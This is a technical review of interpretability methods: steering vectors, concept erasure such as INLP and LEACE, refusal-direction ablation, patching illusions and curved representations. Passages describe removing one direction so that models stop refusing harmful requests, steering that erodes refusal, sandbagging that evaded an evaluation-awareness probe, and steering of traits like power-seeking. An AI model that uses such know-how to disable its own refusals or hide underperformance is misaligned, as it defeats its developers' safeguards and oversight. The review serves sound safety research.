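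The number of controls also matters. An evaluation vector that is no different from ten random ones will still have the largest effect of the eleven about 9% of the time. An evaluator who tries 14 evaluation vectors and reports the best is more likely to get such a result by chance. The evaluator could remove this selection effect by choosing the vector and its strength on one set of scenarios, then testing it against the controls on another.

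Even a vector that passes these tests may detect awareness without controlling the behaviour of interest. *Eval Awareness Steering Detects the Test Not the Sabotage* studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in Llama 3.1 8B. A difference-in-means direction distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of about 0.81 but, according to the paper's title, did not detect the sabotage. Deception probes have the same limitation, since a probe can read information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use.

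Evaluators can also change the test instead of the activations. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe methods from the UK AI Security Institute that rely on more realistic settings. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated it. Rewriting a test can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't push activations along a vector. If a model misbehaved at similar rates on a more realistic test and under steering, general disturbance would be a much less likely explanation for the steered result.

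## Removing a concept by projection

Directional ablation replaces an activation h with h − (v·h)v, where v is a unit vector. This makes the component along v zero for every input. Any other linear probe w now outputs w·h − (v·h)(w·v), which may still reveal the concept. Ablation therefore always disables the probe along v, but whether it removes the concept depends on the choice of v.

### Repeated projection

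In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier for a concept, projected its weight directions out of the representations, and repeated this with new classifiers until linear classifiers could no longer predict the concept. They called this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). On GloVe word vectors with strong male or female associations, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy.

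The earlier example of truth and formality shows why one round of projection may not be enough. Let each activation be t(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is formality, which averages zero in both groups. A probe along (0.8, −0.6) is unaffected by formality and separates true from false statements perfectly. Projecting out that direction leaves (f + 0.6t)(0.6, 0.8), so true statements still score higher on average along (0.6, 0.8), and a second probe can use this difference to predict truth.

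In general, if the class averages differ by δ, projecting out the unit vector v leaves a difference of δ − (v·δ)v. This is zero only if v is parallel to δ, the difference-in-means vector. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) projected out δ itself. This single projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to predict as INLP did, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

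### The condition for complete linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor of the class beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A linear predictor gives an activation h the score w·h + b. A loss is convex if the loss at an average score is never more than the average loss, as with logistic loss and squared error.

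If the classes have the same mean activation, a linear predictor's average score is also the same for every class. When the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that average score. A predictor that always gives this score therefore does at least as well.

Equal class means are necessary because otherwise some linear predictor has lower logistic loss than the best constant predictor. That constant predictor gives class 1 a probability equal to its overall frequency p. At this predictor, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means. If the means differ, moving w a small step along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

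Many edits make the class means equal. LEACE, the method, is the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes it computes

h − [u·(h − μ) / (u·δ)] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ is the mean of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. It measures the concept with a probe, u, and subtracts along a displacement, δ, whereas directional ablation uses one vector for both. The table applies three edits to a true statement with formality 2, whose activation is (2.2, 1.6).

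| Edit | Result | Result for any t and f |
|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe (0.8, −0.6) | (1.56, 2.08) | (f + 0.6t)(0.6, 0.8) |
| Project out the difference in means (1, 0) | (0, 1.6) | f(0, 0.8) |
| LEACE | (1.2, 1.6) | f(0.6, 0.8) |

The first edit leaves some truth behind. The second removes truth but also part of the formality vector, and LEACE removes truth alone.

Damage to other features can change what researchers conclude. The LEACE researchers repeated an earlier study that had used INLP to find where BERT, an older language model, relies on parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE removed 17. The layer where erasure had its largest effect also changed, from layer 6 with INLP to layer 11 with LEACE.

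"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tests the effect of erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of seven language models. In LLaMA 7B, erasing it with LEACE raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between features raised it to 3.24. This is good evidence that the models use linearly stored part-of-speech information. But in three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE was higher than if the model had ignored the context and guessed each token from its overall frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do better than that, so some of the increase probably came from disrupting the model more generally.

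### What equal means leave behind

Suppose an activation h is a single number. In class A it is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and in class B it is always 0. Both classes have mean 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But h² is 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B, so it separates the classes perfectly.

Even a simple threshold on h beats guessing. If the classes are equally common, the rule "A if h is above 0.5" correctly classifies all of B and half of A, or 75% overall. This is consistent with the theorem because the error rate is not a convex loss. Logistic regression on the same data would give h zero weight and assign every example a probability of one half.

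The later layers of a transformer can make such a concept linear again. For example, the outputs of two neurons that compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) sum to |h|, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Erasing the concept again at each layer helps, but the LEACE paper conjectures that no practical edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier while preserving the other information, unless we know in detail how the data was generated.

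*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some linear scores can still rank two classes better than chance when the class means are equal. If class A were −3 a quarter of the time and +1 otherwise, its mean would still be 0, but h would rank A above B with an AUROC of 0.75. A fully trained logistic probe would still have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. That check only confirms the algebra, so a developer needs new data to learn anything more.

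Erasing a concept overall can also conflict with erasing it within groups. A paper by He and colleagues gives the example of chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. Suppose a hospital wants to share the activations for diagnosis without revealing who has a tube. Within each diagnosis, an eraser could give patients with and without a tube the same mean activation, m₁ for a collapsed lung and m₀ for none. Across all patients, the mean activations with and without a tube would still differ by β(m₁ − m₀), where β is the difference in how often the two groups have a collapsed lung. The eraser can remove this difference only by setting m₁ = m₀, which destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis. LEACE equalises the overall means, so if any linear signal for the diagnosis survives, the tube stays linearly readable within at least one diagnosis.

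The same conflict would arise in a language model whose dishonest answers mostly followed harmful requests. Erasing dishonesty overall would either remove the linear signal for harmful requests or leave dishonesty readable within one of the groups.

### Refusal and the single direction

The best-known use of ablation in a chat model is in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reported that removing one direction largely stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the corresponding vector made them refuse harmless ones.

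*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* objects that these two tests treat the vector as two different objects. Adding the vector is a displacement, so its length and sign matter. Removing it depends only on the line it lies on, so v, 3v and −v all give the same result. Each test is valid, but neither supports the stronger claim that refusal has a single direction.

Many directions can also pass both tests. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y is above 1.5, and activations are (1, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. Let v = (cos θ, sin θ), with θ anywhere from 0° to 90°. Removing v from (1, 1) reduces the sum to 1 − sin 2θ, which is at most 1, so the model stops refusing. Adding 2v to (0, 0) gives a sum of at least 2, so the model refuses. Every direction in this range passes both tests, and a researcher who tried only one direction might think it was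 unique.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found regions like this, which they call concept cones, with up to five dimensions in real models. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights, and every direction in it affects refusal. In the toy model, however, refusal still depends on a single number, x + y, so a cone doesn't by itself imply several mechanisms.

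Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that could each be removed without affecting the others. Orthogonality doesn't guarantee this. If a later layer adds ReLU(x) to y, removing x changes y even though the axes are perpendicular. They found several directions that met the stricter condition and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. This is better evidence than the cones, but x and y in the toy model would also meet the condition, so the directions could be separate inputs to one decision.

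The original direction also seems to represent more than refusal. Removing it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by about 3 to 8 points in all seven models compared.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares directions for eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including responses to unsafe, incomplete and impossible requests. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Yet steering along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusals. We would expect this if many displacements raise the same sum, as in the toy model. Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect, with the model still refusing about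 30% to 50% of the time for kinds of refusal unrelated to safety.

The cosines are hard to interpret. For ten of the eleven directions, Joad and colleagues subtracted an average computed from the same pool of harmless prompts. A shared baseline can make unrelated vectors look similar. For example, if a, b and c are orthogonal unit vectors, then a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5. Some of the measured similarity could therefore come from the harmless prompts rather than from anything the refusals have in common.

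### Safety side effects of steering

If a steering vector overlaps with directions that control refusal, it can change refusal without anyone intending it. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested six models using vectors for traits with no explicit link to refusal. It measured how much steering changed each model's compliance with harmful requests, then compared this change with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction.

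In five models, the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation between vectors, but in the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, it explained almost none. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction, such as the one for self-awareness, made models comply more. A vector's topic was a poor guide to its effect on refusal. For instance, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

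An obvious fix is to project the refusal direction out of the steering vector before adding it. In the five larger models, this reduced the average change in compliance by only about 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that the vector may still overlap with other directions that affect refusal, or that later layers may recreate the removed component.

Overlap with a direction can predict damage to refusal very well even when removing that overlap repairs little of the damage. Suppose two directions affect refusal equally, and every steering vector overlaps with the second four times as much as with the first. Overlap with the first would then predict the damage perfectly, but removing that overlap would repair only 20% of it.

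Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched for a better direction to remove. They looked for one whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, and they limited how much it could change the intended steering effect or increase refusals of harmless requests. The table shows how often three models complied with harmful requests, averaged over three steered traits and seven test conditions, most of them adversarial.

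| Steering vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original steering effect on average, depending on the model. When Li and Kasneci removed both limits in one test on Llama, its refusal rate on harmless requests rose by about 50 percentage points.

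They also found that removing two, four or eight dimensions from one steering vector gave no better trade-off than removing one. This comparison can't show that the harmful part of the vector is one-dimensional, because removing a subspace S from a single vector v subtracts only one vector, the projection of v onto S. Removing the direction of that projection gives the same result. The one-dimensional search could therefore reach every solution that the larger searches could, so any differences between them must come from how well each search worked. The learned direction is useful as a repair, but it provides little evidence about how many dimensions refusal occupies.

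### Dormant pathways

Researchers often replace a component instead of deleting it. In subspace patching, they run a model on one prompt but set the activation's component along v to its value from another prompt. If the output changes to match the second prompt, v seems to carry the relevant information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their toy network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is x, and it normally comes from the third coordinate. The first coordinate varies with x but doesn't affect the output. They call the second coordinate dormant because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

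Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two coordinates that the network doesn't use. The activation for x = 1 is (1, 0, 1). Patching along v from an input of 5 gives (3, 2, 1), because the variation in the first coordinate activates the dormant second one. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched the third coordinate.

Ablation has the same problem. For x = 5, removing v from (5, 0, 5) gives (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to 0. Removing the third coordinate instead also reduces the output to 0. So v would appear necessary, although the network doesn't normally use it to compute the answer.

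Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". They searched one MLP layer for a direction that encodes which name came first. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer didn't reduce the preference at all. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

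Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answer that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, they take (0, 0, 1), the coordinate that carries the signal, and remove the part that has no effect on the output. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

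That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a line requires, the output is 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote to their reply that rescaling would increase the loss, but here it eliminates the loss. The illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because in this network both directions reduce to multiples of (0, 2, 1). The test can't distinguish them, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is unreliable here, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction the genuine one. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix separate components of the model.

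Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result is weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that several components can contribute to the same task, so one may matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer. The whole-layer result seems to be the most convincing evidence. If replacing everything in a layer doesn't move the model towards the other answer, but patching one direction within it does, that direction probably isn't what normally determines the model's answer.

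Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and describe such cases as facts about the geometry of the network. Both sides agree that patching can produce an effect through a direction whose parts do not produce it separately. The disagreement matters for refusal because Wollschläger and colleagues found their cones by optimising directions for their effect on the output. Such a search could find dormant pathways as well as ones the model normally uses. The risk may be smaller here because the cones lie in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider these illusions less likely.

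## Curved and multi-dimensional representations

The operations in the earlier sections represent each concept as a line, along which an activation can have more or less of that concept. The days of the week don't fit on a line because they repeat. If they are evenly spaced in order from Monday to Sunday, then Sunday and Monday are at opposite ends, even though they are only one day apart.

The days of the week can be represented as points on a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and each later day is a seventh of a turn further around, about 51 degrees, then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). A linear probe can still pick out any one day. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and negative for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday without error.

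Straight-line steering works less well. Halfway from Monday to Thursday is the point (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday, are both 0.8 away from it. The average of all seven days is the centre itself, which is equally far from every day.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a unit circle with Monday at (1, 0), the difference-in-means vector for Monday against the other days is (1.17, 0). Adding it to Thursday gives (0.27, 0.43), whose angle is closest to Tuesday's. Adding it again brings the angle closest to Monday's. No fixed vector can move every day forward by one, and the average of the seven steps from each day to the next is zero because the steps lead back to the start. A rotation by about 51 degrees does move every day forward by one. This is a linear operation, since it multiplies the activation by a matrix, but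 it isn't the addition of a fixed vector.

### Features that don't split into lines

Any point in a plane has two coordinates, so a sceptic could describe the circle as two ordinary one-dimensional features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that rules this out. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

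- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude are their example.
- The distribution is a mixture of separate cases, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would be like this if each breed had its own direction and no text activated two at once.

A feature that doesn't split in either way is irreducible. On a full circle, knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other, however we rotate the axes, so the coordinates are never independent. A straight line also meets a circle in at most two points, so no line contains much of it. Seven isolated points are a borderline case, since a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore treat irreducibility as a matter of degree and measure it with two scores. The first is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate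 gives about the other under any rotation. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line.

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder latents whose decoder vectors had high cosine similarity, then looked at the part of each activation that a group reconstructed. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by a combination of the two scores. The groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples. There may not be many, or the search may have missed them.

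They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got almost none right.

For the intervention, they trained a probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" onto a circle. They then moved the point to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The probe had ten adjustable weights for only seven days, so it could have forced the days into a rough circle. But the circle also appears without labels, in the two directions along which the activations vary most, and the result also held for the twelve months of the year.

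In Mistral, researchers also placed the point at many positions inside and outside the circle, and the model's answer depended on the angle. Activations for phrases such as "very late on Monday" were shifted from Monday towards Tuesday, which suggests that the model represents time on a continuous scale and not just as seven separate labels.

### Why a model might bend a number line

Models also seem to represent numbers along a curve, even though numbers have an obvious order on a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The straight part tracks the number's overall size. On a circle that repeats every 10, moving 5 steps forward from 7 ends at 2, the last digit of 12. They propose that the models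 add numbers by combining their angles on these circles.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies a curved representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, the model has to work out from tokens alone how many characters the current line contains, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

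A language model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985 after about the second layer. A probe can succeed on such a curve because it needs only one direction along which the count keeps rising, so its success doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a sentence where the next word was "aluminum", changing the count within these dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

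One of the two reasons Gurnee and colleagues give for the bend is resolution. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray from the origin, the last vector would have to be 150 times as long as the first, and normalisation would remove most of the differences in length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

The second reason concerns comparison. An attention head compares two quantities with a dot product. If the count i and the line width k were each stored as a single number, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak where the two nearly match. Suppose instead that the model stores them as angles on a circle, θi and θk. A rotation can shift one by a small offset ε, and the dot product becomes

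cos(θ(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. Some heads in Claude do something close to this. The probe vectors for count and width had cosines of at most about 0.25 in the residual stream, but nearly 1 after one head's matrices had transformed them, with the best match at a count slightly below the width. Different heads use different offsets. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but their sum distinguishes the two.

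The last step is much closer to the usual linear picture. Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary computed from average activations predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Because of the curve, a higher cosine between the vectors for two counts also doesn't always mean a smaller difference in count. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, more distant ones have negative cosines, and still more distant ones have positive cosines again. This happens when many points have to fit into a few dimensions while staying distinguishable.

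Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first using only probing and patching, because they had trained probes for quantities that the model didn't represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from sparse features, each active over a range of counts. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on other models, reports that model size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

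### Do curves contradict the linear representation hypothesis?

A circle lies in a plane, and a plane through the origin is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, and say their title rejects only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", but notes that some principled definitions of "linear" allow curves.

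Olah's definition, based on addition and scaling, is one of these. In the same note for Anthropic, Olah explains that, under this definition, scaling a point on a curved feature must change only the intensity of its meaning, so each point defines a ray from the origin. A change of meaning, such as from Monday to Tuesday, therefore has to be a change of angle.

The weekday circles fit this definition well. In GPT-2, the day activations varied most along the direction representing the feature's intensity, so the full shape was closer to a cone than a circle. Mistral's answers followed the angle. Existing probing and steering results also still hold under this definition, because anyone interested in a single fixed meaning can still use its ray as a direction. Olah thinks that most interpretability work could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change, but that a failure of addition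 or scaling would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

Some networks represent information non-linearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read a list of tokens into one running vector and then repeat the list. The smallest networks used the size of a token's vector to store its position in the list, which the paper calls an onion representation.

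To see how this makes a linear probe fail, suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The network stores the first token at full strength and the second at a tenth of that.

| Sequence | Stored vector | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) | A | A |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) | A | B |
| B, A | (0.1, 1) | B | A |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) | B | B |

The four vectors lie along a straight line in this order. One threshold separates the first tokens, but the second tokens alternate between A and B along the line, so no linear probe can recover them. A decoder has to identify the first token, subtract its vector, and then read the second token from what remains. Scale also doesn't indicate a feature's strength here, because 0.1 × A means that A comes second.

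Onion codes are a clear counterexample to the claim that all neural networks store everything linearly, but they are weak evidence about language models because larger networks of the same kind learned linear representations for the task.

### Steering along a curve

The worked example suggests that a straight path across a circle could cause problems, even if the circle counts as linear. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares straight paths with curved ones in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

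They took activations from layer 28, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged those with the same correct answer. They then built the activation manifold by fitting a spline, a smooth curve through a list of points, to these averages in their natural order. They built a second curve from the square roots of the model's output probabilities, so that ordinary distances would measure how much two distributions differ.

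The table compares the two kinds of path. The correlations measure how well distances between activations matched distances along the output curve. The last two columns measure how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones during steering, so lower is better.

| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Deviation, along curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
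| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues steered from one answer to another by replacing the activation with each of 50 points along a path. Along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, an effect they call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single answer.

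A flat circle would not produce these jumps. Suppose the score for each day is 10 times the dot product of the activation with that day's vector. On the circle, the softmax at the midpoint between Monday and Thursday gives Tuesday and Wednesday about 40% each, so the straight path still passes through the days in order. If each day instead had an orthogonal direction, the same midpoint would give Monday and Thursday 49% each and the other days almost nothing. The jumps therefore suggest that the days spread over more than two dimensions at layer 28. But because seven orthogonal directions would also cause the jumps, they don't show that the days lie on a smooth curve.

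The high correlations are less impressive than they look, for a similar reason. If the average activations were all equally far apart, a curve through them would have about the same length between each pair of neighbours, so distance along it would be roughly proportional to the number of steps. The same would be true of the output curve, so the correlation would be close to 1 even if we had put the weekdays in alphabetical order.

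The smooth transitions also result partly from how the curve is fitted. It passes through the average activation for Tuesday, so we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" there. A stronger test would leave Tuesday out when fitting the curve, then check whether the model still gives that answer at the right point. Researchers could also compare the curve with a path of straight segments from each day to the next. If that path worked equally well, the order of the points would matter more than the curvature between them.

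Wurgaft and colleagues got better evidence by running the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce those outputs, without requiring them to lie near the fitted activation curve. The resulting paths matched that curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight paths. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight paths.

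They also tested a two-dimensional case. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and prompted the model with a long random walk between neighbouring squares, from which it had to infer the grid. The model's activations formed a curved sheet. Steering along one dimension of the sheet moved the predictions horizontally across the grid with little vertical change, while steering along a straight path again made them jump.

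Their most dramatic numbers come from a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley. Distances along the curve correlated with behavioural distance at 0.99, while straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06. But the researchers computed the "behaviour" from how close each activation was to the average activation for each position, so the distances being compared were not independent. The images are more convincing. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight path produced blurred cars and then a jump to the end.

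Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, returned to the four language tasks and found almost no advantage for the spline. On weekdays, its deviation score was 0.1011, against 0.1014 for the straight line, and the straight line did slightly better on months and ages. However, they used the instruction-tuned version of the model, and neither path steered it well. At the end of the path, the target was the most likely answer for only 29% of weekday pairs. The results are therefore weak evidence about which path is better, but they do show that the spline's original advantage is sensitive to the setup.

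Oozeer and colleagues also learned a geometry from differences between the model's outputs, without using information about which activations belonged to which day or the order of the days. Paths under this geometry had much lower deviation scores for weekdays (0.0085) and months, but higher ones for letters and ages. These paths reached the target more strongly on all four tasks. Part of this gain probably came from replacing the whole activation, whereas the other two methods changed only 64 dimensions of it.

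### From weekdays to beliefs and traits

A straight path can also change something the researcher meant to leave alone. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the curve's mean and spread. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 while the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations followed a curved path.

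They then computed a difference-in-means vector from 300 to 700 and steered partway along it. When the mean of the predictions reached 500, their spread was much too wide. Following the bent path moved the mean while keeping the spread close to 100.

A straight path doesn't necessarily widen the distribution. At the last layer, before normalisation, averaging two activations averages their scores for each possible number. The logarithm of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ is −(x − μ)²/(2σ²), plus a constant. If the model's scores matched this formula exactly, averaging those for 300 and 700 would give a bell curve centred on 500 with the same spread. The real scores must differ from the formula, perhaps far from the mean, where the probabilities are tiny, or because normalisation rescales the activation.

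Linear probes could identify which of nine means the model had inferred, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But steering with the difference between two of these probe vectors also distorted the predictions. A probe trained to distinguish two nearby means was of little use for distinguishing distant ones. A researcher who tested only one pair of means could have mistaken a local direction for a global one.

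Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation for a new combination of mean and spread by adding the shift for each, but the predictions missed the true activations. This failure of addition is a more serious problem for Olah's definition than curvature is. A defender could treat the mean and spread as a single two-dimensional feature, but would then have to fit a surface instead of combining two curves.

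Whether representations of traits such as power-seeking are curved matters more for alignment. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't need a known order like that of the weekdays. The method describes each activation by a few coordinates built from products of its entries. It takes a straight step in those coordinates, then finds an activation that approximately matches the result, so the path through the original space can bend.

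The first test of Curveball used artificial data from patches of spheres with adjustable curvature. Curveball and straight steering performed similarly at low curvature, but at high curvature straight steering pushed points far from the surface. Overall, Curveball got at least about as close to the target as straight steering did in 73% of the conditions. However, the test raised the curvature by shrinking the spheres. From the lowest curvature to the highest, the radius fell 200-fold while the range of steering strengths stayed the same. A straight step could therefore overshoot because it was too long for the data, which would also happen on a small flat patch.

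The next table shows how much each method increased eight traits in two small language models. For the first four traits, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the trait. For the other four, they are increases in a score out of 100 that another model gave to written answers.

| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5 mini, straight |
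|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball's results are mixed, although Raval and colleagues describe it as consistently better. It did best on the multiple-choice questions, but straight steering barely affected Phi on any of them, so the comparison may have used a poor layer or strength for straight steering. On Llama's written answers, straight steering did much better for humour and rudeness.

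They also report direct evidence of curvature in the activations for four traits. They trained networks to compress the activations, then divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. They treat ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat space. But the two distances can have different units. If the network compressed a flat space by a factor of five, every ratio would be 5. Variation in the ratio between regions would be more informative, though uneven compression could also cause that.

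Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the brittleness and side effects of ordinary steering come from treating a curved space as flat. This may be true of behavioural traits, but noisy vectors and saturation can cause similar problems without curvature. They acknowledge that their tasks have simple, known structure that shows up directly in the next word, and that nobody has tested whether concepts such as refusal and sycophancy work the same way.

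### The cost of allowing any nonlinear map

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows why allowing representations to have any shape is a problem, even if straight lines sometimes fail. The paper is about causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher chooses a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, changes a variable and the matching part of the activation, and checks whether the network and the algorithm then give the same output.

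They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm if the map can be any invertible function. In one experiment, flexible enough maps let language models with random, untrained weights pass it perfectly on the task of completing sentences like "John gave a bottle of milk to". These models couldn't do the task, so the success came from the maps.

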